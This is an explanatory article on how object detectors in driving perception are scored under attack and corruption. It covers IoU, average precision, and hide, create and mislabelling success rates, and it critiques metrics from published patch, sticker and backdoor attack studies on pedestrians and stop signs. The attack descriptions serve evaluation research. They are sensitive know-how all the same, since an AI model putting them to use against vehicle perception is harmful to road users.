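# Measuring how well object detectors withstand attack and corruption: hide and create attacks, success rates and performance ratios in driving perception

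## How a detector is scored, and what hiding or creating an object means

An object detector is a program that finds objects of chosen classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, in sensor data. On a car, the sensor is usually a camera or a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The driving software uses the detector's output to plan the car's next move, so the car may fail to brake if the detector misses a pedestrian, or brake unnecessarily if it detects one who isn't there.

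Detectors make both errors in ordinary use. An attacker can also cause them, for instance with a printed pattern on a stop sign, and fog, snow, blur or sensor noise can make them more frequent. Robustness research measures how much worse a detector performs under such conditions. Most of its measures build on scoring rules designed for clean data, meaning data without attack or added corruption, and share their quirks.

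### What a detector puts out

A detection is a single output of a detector and consists of a box, a class label and a confidence score. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, describes the ideal box as fitting tightly around its object. The box is a rectangle in a camera image and a three-dimensional block in a LiDAR point cloud.

Most detectors produce several overlapping boxes for the same object and then remove the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. For a given class, the algorithm keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards the other boxes whose overlap with it exceeds a set limit, and then repeats this with the boxes that remain (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). Some newer detectors, such as DETR, predict the final set of boxes directly and skip this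 step.

Many of the surviving boxes have low scores, so whoever deploys the detector sets a confidence threshold and discards every detection below it. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) gives the example of a system that applied a threshold of 0.8 to the detector SSD. A high threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes correct detections with low scores.

The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower an object's score to hide it. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker need only push the confidence in the object's box, or the probability of its class, below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a pedestrian with a score of 0.82 disappears if the score drops by 0.03, while one with a score of 0.99 disappears only if it drops by almost 0.2.

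### Overlap and matching

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects, the so-called ground truth. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

The value runs from 0, for boxes that do not touch, to 1, for identical boxes. In three dimensions, volume replaces area.

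If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector predicts a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share an area of 80 × 50 = 4000 pixels. Together they cover 5000 + 5000 − 4000 = 6000 pixels, so the IoU is 4000/6000 = 0.67. The detection matches the car if the required IoU is at least 0.5, but if it is at least 0.7, the car counts as missed even though the detector found something there.

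IoU is stricter than it looks. For these boxes, a sideways error of up to 33 pixels passes at a threshold of 0.5, about 17 pixels at 0.7, and between 2 and 3 pixels at 0.95. Errors in two directions add up, so a box 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low has an IoU of only 0.47. *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, a study of how image compression affects detection, therefore warns against comparing scores based on different IoU thresholds.

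A detection matches a real object only if it has the right class and enough overlap, and each real object can match only one detection. When several detections qualify, evaluators use different rules to choose one. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) chooses the detection with the highest confidence. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, 2020) chooses the one with the highest IoU, a rule taken from the PASCAL VOC 2012 detection challenge.

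A detection that matches an object is a true positive, a detection that matches nothing is a false positive, and an object without a matching detection is a false negative. An extra box on a real car therefore counts as a false positive. At a threshold of 0.7, the misplaced box in the example above produces both a false positive and a false negative. A rise in false positives does not by itself show that a detector reports objects that are not there.

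### Precision, recall and average precision

Two ratios summarise the counts:

Precision = true positives / all detections

Recall = true positives / all real objects

Both depend on the confidence threshold. Padilla and colleagues work through a small case with 15 real objects in seven images and 24 detections, using a lenient IoU threshold of 0.3. Their list of detections gives the following values at four confidence thresholds:

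| Confidence threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| none | 7 | 17 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

As the threshold falls, recall can only rise or stay level, while precision may move either way and usually declines. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. Because the raw curve zigzags, evaluators smooth it first. At each recall level they use the highest precision that the detector reaches at that level or any higher one:

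AP = Σ (Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ) × P(Rₙ₊₁)

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive recall values, and P(R) is the smoothed precision at recall R. In the small example, the sum is 24.56%. An older method, which averages the smoothed precision at eleven evenly spaced recall levels, gives 26.84% for the same 24 detections. The difference of about two percentage points comes only from the method of calculation, and Padilla and colleagues complain that researchers usually do not say in their papers which method they used.

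AP describes one class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values of all classes. For results on COCO, a collection of more than 200,000 images with 80 object classes, the evaluator also averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards boxes that fit closely. In the published results that Padilla and colleagues collected, the detectors YOLOv3 and RetinaNet score almost the same at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with 57.9 and 59.1. RetinaNet leads by more at 0.75, with 42.3 against 34.4 for YOLOv3, and on the average over all ten thresholds, with 39.1 against 33.0.

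Papers use "AP" and "mAP" inconsistently. They often label COCO results "AP" even though these average over classes, and Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for the average over IoU thresholds, so readers have to check each paper's definition.

A more serious problem for driving is that AP summarises a detector's behaviour over all confidence thresholds, whereas the driving software acts on the detections that remain after one threshold. Oksuz and colleagues point out that AP cannot be used to choose that threshold, because discarding detections can only shrink the area under the curve, so the best policy by AP alone would be to discard nothing.

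They also construct three sets of detections for the same COCO image to show that very different errors can produce the same AP. In the first set, half of the detections are false positives and no object is missing. In the second, there are no false positives, but half of the objects are missing. The third has badly placed boxes. In a car, the first kind of error could cause braking for objects that aren't there and the second could cause a collision, but AP does not distinguish between them.

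AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) demonstrates with two sets of identical boxes. If a disturbance halved every score a detector gives, the order would stay the same, and so would AP. But no score could exceed 0.5, so a car with a threshold of 0.6 would receive no detections. Real disturbances are less uniform, but the example shows that AP can stay stable while the detector becomes useless at the threshold in use. False positives also don't lower AP if their confidence is lower than that of the last correct detection.

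### Hiding, creating and mislabelling

A hide attack makes a detector miss an object that exists, which is scored as a false negative. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses "false-negative attack" as another name for it. A create attack makes a detector report an object that does not exist, which is scored as a false positive. Zhao and colleagues call the two types hiding and appearing attacks, while Nguyen and colleagues call them object vanishing and object fabrication.

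Only misses induced by the attack should count as successes. A detector also misses some objects on clean images, so a fair count needs the clean result for comparison. Xiang and Mittal, who built a defence against hide attacks, credit it with protecting an object only if the system detected that object correctly on the clean image. On the attacked image they accept a box that covers only part of the object, because the attacker's patch may leave only part of it recognisable. Many such boxes would fail an ordinary IoU rule, so whether an object counts as hidden can depend on how much overlap the evaluator requires.

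The definition of creating an object is similarly unclear. Nguyen and colleagues count redundant boxes as fabrication, along with objects that do not exist. One attack they describe, Daedalus, raises confidence scores and shrinks boxes until they overlap too little for non-maximum suppression to remove them, producing many false positives. Some of these may sit on real objects, and a planner would probably treat five boxes on one parked car differently from one box on an empty lane.

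In a mislabelling attack, the detector still finds the object but gives it the wrong class. Evaluators match detections class by class, so a pedestrian labelled as a car counts as a missed pedestrian and a false car, which adds the same amount to the totals as hiding one object and creating another.

Xiang and Mittal argue that missing an object on the road is more dangerous than mislabeling it. A self-driving car that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian can still stop in time, but it may not if it detects nothing. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for traffic signs, whose meaning depends entirely on the label. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is effectively the same as missing it.

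### Why created objects are harder to count

A hide attack can succeed only on objects the detector finds in the clean image. If a street scene contains twelve cars and the detector finds ten of them, the attack can hide at most ten. Hiding six is a success rate of 60%, and 100% unambiguously means hiding all ten.

There is no such limit on the number of objects an attack can create. Padilla and colleagues note that any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report, so true negatives, the correct non-detections, are not used in scoring detectors. Without them there is no false positive rate in the usual statistical sense, because that rate divides false positives by all the cases in which one could have occurred. Nguyen and colleagues include such a rate among their measures, with true negatives in the denominator, but those true negatives cannot be counted.

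*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable substitute that papers on create attacks use, which is to report false positives as a share of all detections. However, the denominator changes with the attack. Suppose an attacker creates ten objects in a scene where the detector also reports ten real ones. The share is 10/20, or 50%. If the same attack also hides five of the real objects, the share rises to 10/15, or 67%, although the number of created objects has not changed.

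Fixed limits on output do not solve the problem either. COCO's rules, for example, consider at most 100 detections per image, but that limit is a benchmark convention and is unrelated to how many phantom objects a street could hold. Experimenters can instead put up one poster per trial, record whether the detector reports the intended object, and divide the number of successes by the number of trials. They can also report the number of created objects per image or frame. Neither figure is on the same scale as a hide rate, so reporting 60% for both hiding and creating does not show that the two are equally easy.

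### Attacks, corruptions and what the attacker knows

An attack is a change someone makes to the input to cause an error, while a corruption, such as fog, blur, sensor noise or image compression, degrades the input without that intent. An attacker searches for the most damaging change, so a score under attack is close to the worst case for that attack method. A score under corruption measures how the detector performs in conditions the car may meet in ordinary driving.

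A digital attack alters the data before they reach the detector, typically by changing the pixels of a stored image. A physical attack alters the scene in front of the sensor, for example with a sticker, and has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Nguyen and colleagues observe that full real-world evaluations are very expensive. Some researchers simulate physical stickers instead.

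In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on another detector and hope it also works on the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. White-box success rates are usually higher than black-box ones for the same detector, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the attacker's access is stated.

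### Success rates and robustness ratios

Researchers report the effect of all this in two main ways. An attack success rate (ASR) is a share of attempts:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

Each paper defines what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. An attempt may be an object, an image, a video frame or a whole scene. Winter and colleagues call success "a subjective matter" and therefore consider direct comparison between papers impossible.

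A robustness ratio compares a detector with itself:

Robustness ratio = score under attack or corruption / clean score

A detector whose mAP falls from 0.60 on clean images to 0.45 in fog has a performance ratio of 0.75. The ratio suits corruptions such as fog well, because they have no intended result that could be counted as a success. It also works for attacks, but it combines hidden, created and mislabelled objects into one number. A robust detector has a low ASR and a high ratio.

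The two measures can also contradict each other. An ASR for hiding is usually measured at one confidence threshold, while a ratio of mAP values covers all thresholds. In the example of the halved scores, with the car's threshold at 0.6, the hide success rate would be 100%, but the robustness ratio would be 1.0, the same as for a detector that the attack had not affected.

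## Attacks on still images: success counted by object and by image

An experimenter can run a detector on the clean and attacked versions of a stored image and compare the two sets of boxes. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, used this comparison to define separate success rates for hiding, creating and mislabelling objects. Later researchers have changed the overlap and confidence they require and the unit they count. Under their different rules, the same image can have a hide rate of 0%, 100% or several values in between.

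### The TOG success rates

Chow and colleagues compared four digital attacks, including their own family, TOG (targeted objectness gradient). TOG is a white-box attack that changes nearly every pixel of an image, but none by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness steps. It works mainly on objectness, the detector's estimate of how likely a candidate box is to contain any object. Over ten small steps, the hide version lowers objectness across the whole image and the create version raises it. A third version leaves the boxes in place and changes their labels.

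The success rate for hiding is a share of objects:

Hide ASR = objects detected on the clean images that no detection covers after the attack / all objects detected on the clean images

In symbols, let D be the set of test images, O(x) the detections on a clean image x, and O(x′) the detections on its attacked version x′. The vertical bars give the number of items in a set, and t is the IoU at which one box covers another:

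Hide ASR = Σₓ |{o in O(x) : IoU(o, o′) < t for every o′ in O(x′)}| / Σₓ |O(x)|

If the detector finds 1,000 objects in the clean images and no box covers 600 of them after the attack, the success rate is 60%. Every object counts equally, so a street scene with 30 objects affects the result as much as 30 scenes with one object each.

The reference is the detector's own output on the clean image, not human-drawn boxes. The count therefore rightly excludes objects that the detector already misses on the clean image. However, it includes false alarms on the clean image, so removing one counts as hiding an object. The formula also ignores class, so a pedestrian relabeled as a car still has a covering box and does not count as hidden.

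The success rate for creating is a share of images:

Create ASR = images with more detections after the attack than before / all images

Create ASR = |{x in D : |O(x′)| > |O(x)|}| / |D|

Suppose there are 100 test images with ten detected objects each. A hide attack that removes 600 objects scores 60%. A create attack that adds one box to each of 60 images also scores 60%, and so does one that adds 1,000 boxes to each of them, even though the detector reports 60 phantom objects in the first case and 60,000 in the second.

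Comparing totals can also miss created objects. If the detector finds five cars in the clean image, and the attack hides three of them and creates two false ones, the total falls to four and the attack counts as a failure. Conversely, a second box on a real car raises the total and counts as a success, even though the attack has created no new object. To avoid both errors, an evaluator would have to check where the additional boxes are.

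For mislabelling, Chow and colleagues return to counting objects. A clean detection counts as mislabelled if a box in the attacked image overlaps it with an IoU of at least t and carries the label the attacker chose. Raising t makes mislabelling harder, because the attack needs a better-placed box, but makes hiding easier, because fewer of the surviving boxes qualify. A high t can therefore make a detector look weak against hiding and strong against mislabelling.

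### What the TOG experiments found

The experiments used the complete test sets of two collections of everyday photographs, 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC and 5,000 from COCO. Neither is a driving dataset. The detectors were two versions of YOLOv3 with different backbones (the part of the network that extracts image features), two versions of SSD with different input sizes, and Faster R-CNN. For COCO, Chow and colleagues report only one YOLOv3 model, because the results were very similar. All values are mAP in percent:

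| Detector and dataset | Clean | After hide attack | After create attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input, VOC | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input, VOC | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 |

An attacker with full access could thus make all of these detectors useless with changes that are hard to see. But mAP does not show whether they fail by missing objects or by reporting false ones.

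The success rates were meant to show this difference, but Chow and colleagues report none for hiding or creating, and they give no value for t. Instead they plot the number of detections at different confidence thresholds. The hide attack lowers this number at every threshold and the create attack raises it sharply, which confirms that the attacks work as intended. However, readers cannot calculate the success rates from these curves.

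They do report success rates for mislabelling. When the attack targeted the label that the detector scored as least likely, the detector gave a wrong label to nearly all objects but the targeted label to fewer than 80%, and only the latter count as successes.

The figures also depend on the attacker preparing images for the same detector and input size that will be used to process them. Chow and colleagues prepared images against Faster R-CNN with the untargeted version of TOG, which is meant to cause any kind of error. These images barely affected the smaller SSD model, whose mAP fell from 76.11% to 75.80%. Images prepared for YOLOv3 at 416 pixels reduced its mAP to 0.56% at that size, but only to 25.26% when the model received them at 352 pixels.

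An attack can even have a different effect when it is transferred to another detector. In one example, an image meant to make the smaller SSD model mislabel objects made the larger SSD model report additional objects instead. An experimenter who tests attacks on unfamiliar detectors therefore has to classify each result by what the detector did, regardless of what the attacker intended.

### A stricter rule for pedestrians

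Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, consider a more realistic attacker, who covers part of a pedestrian with a printed patch and does not know which detector the car uses. They call their attack P3A. They argue that both mAP and the usual success rate exaggerate the danger of such patches. The usual rate is

ASR = 1 − true positives after the attack / reference objects

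where a true positive needs an IoU of at least 0.5. A patch often breaks a person's box into fragments, for instance one box around the head and another around the lower body, none of which reaches 0.5. In other cases the detector returns a single box around the upper body. Both measures then treat the person as missed. Cao and colleagues show images on which mAP drops almost to zero although every person still has at least one box. A car, they argue, would still slow down or stop for half a pedestrian.

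Their alternative, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), uses a much stricter test for each person and then counts images:

A person counts as hidden if IoU = 0 with every detection on the attacked image.

PASR = images with at least one hidden person / images in which the detector finds a person when clean

They use the clean detections as the reference, so people the detector missed before the attack cannot count as successes. They also drop images in which the detector finds nobody. As with the TOG formula, a false alarm on the clean image stays in the reference and can later count as a hidden person.

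Safety is also the reason for counting images. A car that detects nine pedestrians and misses the tenth can still hit the tenth, and an average over all ten hides this. Cao and colleagues cite rules for automatic emergency braking, including the American standard FMVSS 127, as evidence that regulators tolerate no missed pedestrian. The comparison is loose, because those tests examine whether a car reacts in time during an approach, not whether its detector finds everyone in every image. They also quote a line about a 100% pass rate, but they link to the website of AB Dynamics, a test-equipment company, rather than to the regulation.

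The claim about half a pedestrian is also an assumption, since they did not connect the detectors to driving software. It is plausible for a box around the upper body. But a system that estimates distance from box height would place a pedestrian with a half-height box twice as far away, and a box that overlaps only a person's elbow also has an IoU above 0.

### What P3A achieved, and what random noise achieved

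Cao and colleagues trained eight patches, each on a different detector, using photographs of people from the INRIA dataset. They then tested each patch on other detectors and datasets, including seven driving datasets such as KITTI, BDD100K and nuScenes. From the driving datasets, they kept only images in which YOLOv3 finds at least one person. Averaged over these datasets and the detectors the patch was not trained on, PASR ranged from 44.88% for the patch trained on YOLOv4 to 65.99% for the one trained on SSD. The mean across the eight patches was 54.7%, compared with 46.1% for T-SEA, the earlier attack on which P3A builds.

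PASR somewhat favors P3A because P3A's training lowers both the confidence of the remaining boxes and their overlap with the person, while T-SEA's training targets only confidence. But P3A also does better on mAP and ASR in most comparisons, so the choice of measure cannot explain its whole lead.

More revealing is a control with patches of random noise, which contain no attack at all. The following results are averages over eight datasets, and the two attack patches were trained on YOLOv2:

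| Patch | PASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, Faster R-CNN | PASR, YOLOv4 | ASR, YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.07% | 17.04% | 18.22% | 13.09% |
| T-SEA | 26.03% | 32.41% | 23.16% | 26.41% |
| P3A | 47.46% | 52.55% | 31.20% | 34.18% |

Across all eight detectors, a noise patch reaches a PASR of 16% to 23%, presumably because covering part of each person is enough to make the detector miss some small or partly concealed pedestrians. A PASR of 31% on YOLOv4 is therefore only 13 percentage points higher than that of noise. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA beats noise by 3 points in PASR but by 15 points in ASR. Most of its additional successes on this detector therefore seem to be badly placed boxes rather than missed people, which is the exaggeration that Cao and colleagues describe.

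PASR is measured against the clean detections, so it is zero by definition for an unaltered image. The clean image is therefore a poor baseline for a patch attack, and a PASR without a noise control is hard to interpret. Many papers on hide attacks could use the same control, whatever their rule for counting success.

Cao and colleagues also tested the patch on the road. They filmed with a phone from a car as it approached a standing person at about 7 km/h, with the patch attached to the person's chest on a sheet of A4 paper. With blank paper, the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the P3A patch, YOLOv4-tiny lost the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, during the last few metres before contact. The longest gap with T-SEA was 9 frames. The test was small and at low speed, but success is much easier to define with one person directly in front of the car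 than in a crowded street.

### Neighbours and crowds

The requirement of zero overlap can miss successful attacks when people stand close together. For example, two pedestrians may have boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 high that overlap in a strip 5 pixels wide. The boxes share 500 pixels and together cover 7,500, so their IoU is 0.07. If an attack removes only the left pedestrian's box, the detector has lost that person completely, but the person does not count as hidden because the remaining box still overlaps their ground-truth box. The same person would count as hidden under the TOG formula with t = 0.5.

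False boxes can likewise make hidden pedestrians count as detected. If an attack hid every pedestrian but also made the detector report one object as large as the whole image, that box would overlap everyone and the PASR would be 0%. The printed formula also sets no condition on the class of the overlapping box, so, read literally, a box on a parked car can count as a detection of the pedestrian in front of it.

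Counting by image has the opposite tendency. If an attack hides each person with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people disappears is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% chance per person, the results are:

| People in the image | Chance that the image counts as a success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The patch is equally effective in every row. In a scene with five people, a 4.4% chance per person is enough to produce an image-level rate of 20%, which is about what random noise achieves. Real successes are not independent, because people in the same image share the light, the camera and often the distance. If all the people in an image always vanished together, the image-level rate would stay at 10% for any number of people. Real scenes probably fall between this case and full independence.

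For the P3A patch trained on SSD, PASR is higher than ASR on all seven driving datasets, for example 75.81% against 71.46% on nuImages. If both measures use the same detections, only the switch from counting people to counting images can explain this. The zero-overlap rule cannot raise the rate, because anyone with no overlapping box is also missed under the usual rule. On INRIA, a set of ordinary photographs of people, PASR is lower than ASR, at 31.09% against 36.42%. The patch therefore appears to work about 2.4 times as well on nuImages as on INRIA when judged by PASR, but about twice as well when judged by ASR. Neither measure separates the strength of the patch from the size and number of the people in the pictures.

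The two measures can also rank attacks differently. On INRIA, with patches trained on YOLOv4, P3A has a higher ASR than T-SEA (54.59% against 41.42%) but a lower PASR (17.36% against 23.27%). Cao and colleagues take such cases as evidence that measures based on mAP are misleading. They may be right, but masking by neighbours could also contribute, and the published rates do not show whether it does.

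The formula also doesn't fully match the safety argument. Cao and colleagues write about missing a critical pedestrian, especially one near or in the car's path, but the formula counts any pedestrian, including someone on the far pavement 60 metres away. Small, distant pedestrians are the easiest to miss. A rate restricted to people in the car's path would fit the argument better. If that isn't possible, reporting the zero-overlap rate per person alongside the rate per image would show how much of a PASR comes from crowding.

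### Requiring high confidence

In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that repaints an image with a generative model and replaces the regions that change most. To test hide attacks in the real world, they attached a 12-inch-square printed patch to a person and selected 600 video frames. An attack succeeds on a frame if no box has both a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person. Without the defence, the success rate against YOLOv3 was 99% indoors, 80% in outdoor light and 100% in outdoor shadow. Against Faster R-CNN, it was between 36% and 43%.

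Ma and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.9 on the grounds that everyone in the frames is clearly visible, so a detector should be confident. But with this threshold, a person can count as hidden even when the detector still reports them. Faster R-CNN normally discards detections below 0.7, according to Chow and colleagues, so a person with a score of 0.85 would count as hidden but still reach the driving software. Ma and colleagues give no rate for the same people without a patch, so it is unclear how many frames would fail anyway. With their defence, the rate falls to between 17% and 26% for YOLOv3 and to at most 9% for Faster R-CNN, so both detectors can reach scores above 0.9 in most frames.

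The threshold may also affect the comparison between detectors. On digitally altered INRIA images, the same type of patch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 from 0.910 to 0.498 and that of Faster R-CNN from 0.963 to 0.510. The robustness ratios are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.53, but on the video frames the attack succeeded about twice as often against YOLOv3. The threshold is only one possible cause, because the images also differed and the patch in the video was printed rather than digital. But a detector that generally gives high scores has an advantage at a threshold of 0.9, however robust it is.

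For create attacks, Ma and colleagues use 873 photographs from APRICOT, a collection of printed patches in real scenes. Under APRICOT's rule, an image counts as a success if the detector wrongly predicts at least one box with a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. Each image contains exactly one patch, so the number of images equals the number of attempts. Unlike the TOG formula, the rule checks the position of the created object. Without a defence, 42.4% of the patches meant to create any object succeeded, compared with 8.2% of those meant to create an object of a particular class.

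Both thresholds favour the attacker. A person detected with a confidence of 0.5 still counts as hidden, while a false object detected with the same confidence counts as created. A car that applies one threshold to all its detections could not make both errors at that confidence.

### Requiring that everything disappears

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, in which an attacker manipulates training so that the detector behaves normally until a trigger, here a mug, appears. The paper's definition of hiding is the reverse of PASR. An image counts as a success only if every object of the chosen class is missing, meaning no detection reaches the required IoU with any of them. A second version requires every object of every class to be missing.

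When an attack must hide every object in an image, success becomes less likely as the number of objects grows. An attack that hides each object with a probability of 90% hides all ten objects in an image in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases. An attack that hides each object with a probability of 10% has a PASR of 65% in the same scene, so the much weaker attack has nearly twice the success rate.

The printed definition also counts an image as a success if it contains no object of the chosen class, because every such object is trivially missing. Liu and colleagues probably did not intend this. If 40 of 100 test images contain a stop sign, a backdoor that hides no stop signs would still score 60%. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out the other 60 images, but the formula does not exclude them. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues describe the success rate as a percentage of objects, although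 their formulas count images.

They also compare the output with human annotations rather than with the detector's output on the clean image, so an object that the detector missed even without the attack counts in the attacker's favor. Similarly, an attack that aims to create objects succeeds if a single box has too little overlap with any real object, even if that box is an ordinary false alarm or a badly placed box on a real car.

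### One image under six rules

Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 finds four pedestrians, Anna, Ben, Clara and David, in a clean image. After an attack, Anna has no box near her. Ben has no box of his own, but David's box overlaps his outline with an IoU of 0.07. Clara has a box around her upper body, with an IoU of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.95. David's box has an IoU of 0.9, but its confidence has dropped to 0.7.

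| Rule | Who counts as hidden | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TOG formula, t = 0.5 | Anna, Ben, Clara | 75% of people |
| TOG formula, t = 0.3 | Anna, Ben | 50% of people |
| Zero overlap, counted by person | Anna | 25% of people |
| PASR | Anna, so the image counts | 100% of images |
| DISPATCH rule, applied to each person | all four | 100% of people |
| DETOUR rule, IoU 0.5 | not all four, so the image does not count | 0% of images |

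If Anna had not been in the picture, the PASR would be 0% instead of 100%, even though the detector would miss Ben in both cases. The result of the TOG formula with t = 0.5 would fall only slightly, from 75% to 67%.

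## Stop signs on the road: success per video frame and missed stops

A camera on a moving car records a stop sign in dozens or hundreds of frames, and a detector may find the sign in some of them and miss it in others. Zhao and colleagues, who tested hide and create attacks side by side, therefore counted frames:

Frame success rate = frames in which the attack fools the detector / all frames in the video

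This rate measures the detector over a stretch of road. Whether the car stops also depends on which frames fail, how the driving software combines the frames and how fast the car is going.

### Hiding and creating a stop sign

For the hide attack, Zhao and colleagues bought a real stop sign and covered 20% to 25% of it with printed stickers. For the create attack, they printed a 60 cm square poster designed to make a detector report a stop sign. They filmed both with phones and ran YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on the recordings. In their most detailed test, with attacks prepared for YOLOv3, they divided distances from 5 to 25 metres into 5-metre bands and filmed at angles of 0°, 30°, 45° and 60° on a sunny and a cloudy day.

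The hide attack worked better from far away and from the side. Averaged over the four angles, it succeeded in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in 70% between 10 and 15 metres. Averaged over all distances, it succeeded in 83% of frames at 60° and in 60% head-on. The create attack worked better up close. On the cloudy day it succeeded in over 98% of frames at every angle between 5 and 10 metres, while on the sunny day its success fell rapidly beyond 15 metres. The detector has fewer pixels to work with at longer distances, which makes hiding a sign easier and creating one harder.

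A detector may also miss a distant sign without any attack. As a control, Zhao and colleagues measured how often YOLOv3 detected the unaltered sign:

| Distance | Head-on | At 30° | At 45° | At 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 20–25 m | 93% | 84% | 90% | 72% |

Between 20 and 25 metres, YOLOv3 found the bare sign in 85% of frames on average, so about 15 of every 100 frames would have counted as successes without an attack. If those 15 were also successes during the attack, the attack hid the sign in 74 of the other 85, or 87%. The same calculation gives 70% for 10 to 15 metres. Poor visibility therefore explains very little of the difference between the two bands. It matters more at 60° in the farthest band, where the detector missed the bare sign in 28% of frames.

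However, the control sign had no stickers. Cao and colleagues found that patches of random noise hide some pedestrians, so ordinary stickers covering a fifth of a stop sign might also cause some misses.

The scene around the sign also has a large effect on the success rate. Outdoors, the hide attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 53% of frames when the sign was on its pole and 76.6% when it was not. Indoors, the rates were 92.4% with the pole and 100% without it. Detectors learn from photographs of stop signs on poles beside roads, and they recognise a sign more reliably in that setting. Filming a loose sign in a laboratory can therefore give almost twice the success rate of filming a mounted sign outdoors.

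A detector that resists hide attacks may still be easy to fool with a false sign. Zhao and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN on outdoor videos of their attacks on YOLOv3. The hide attack succeeded in 9% of frames and the create attack in 56.2%. They suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones hard to hide and false ones easy to create.

They also filmed from a moving car, starting 25 metres from the sign or poster:

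| Attack and speed | Straight road | Crossroads, turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Hide, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hide, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Create, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Create, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

A car covers 25 metres in 15 seconds at 6 km/h and in 3 seconds at 30 km/h. At 30 frames per second, that is about 450 frames per approach at the lower speed and 90 at the higher. A person drove the car and no driving software received the detections, so the test could not show whether an automated car would have stopped.

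### Why a frame rate is not a probability of harm

At 30 km/h, a car moves 28 cm between two frames, so the sign looks almost the same in both. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Ninety frames from one approach are therefore much weaker evidence than 90 separate approaches, and a frame success rate of 75% does not mean the car would fail to stop three times out of four.

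The car's distance from the sign when the detector misses it also matters. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h, 12 metres from 30 km/h and 21 metres from 40 km/h. At 30 km/h, missing the sign until the car is 15 metres away does little harm, but first detecting it at 5 metres is too late. Zhao and colleagues consider hiding a sign most dangerous at distances above 10 metres, because a car that first detects it at 10 metres may be unable to stop in time. A created sign is most dangerous close up, where it may cause sudden braking.

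Driving software also rarely acts on a single frame. It usually includes a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames and estimates how the object moves. According to *ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, a tracker typically starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the object has been missing for a set number of frames. A tracker can therefore keep following a sign when the detector briefly misses it. But if the detector finds the sign only occasionally, the tracker may never start following it.

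Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, apply a comparable rule in a driving simulation. The car begins to stop once the detector has found the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Suppose a car approaches a sign at 30 km/h from 25 metres away and records 90 frames, and the detector misses the sign in 60 of them. The frame success rate of the attack is then 67%, but the outcome depends on which 30 frames contain a detection:

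| Frames in which the detector finds the sign | Where the car begins to brake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every third frame | nowhere | drives past the sign |
| The last 30 frames | about 8 m before the sign | too late for gentle braking |
| The first 30 frames | about 24 m before the sign | stops in time, if it remembers the sign |

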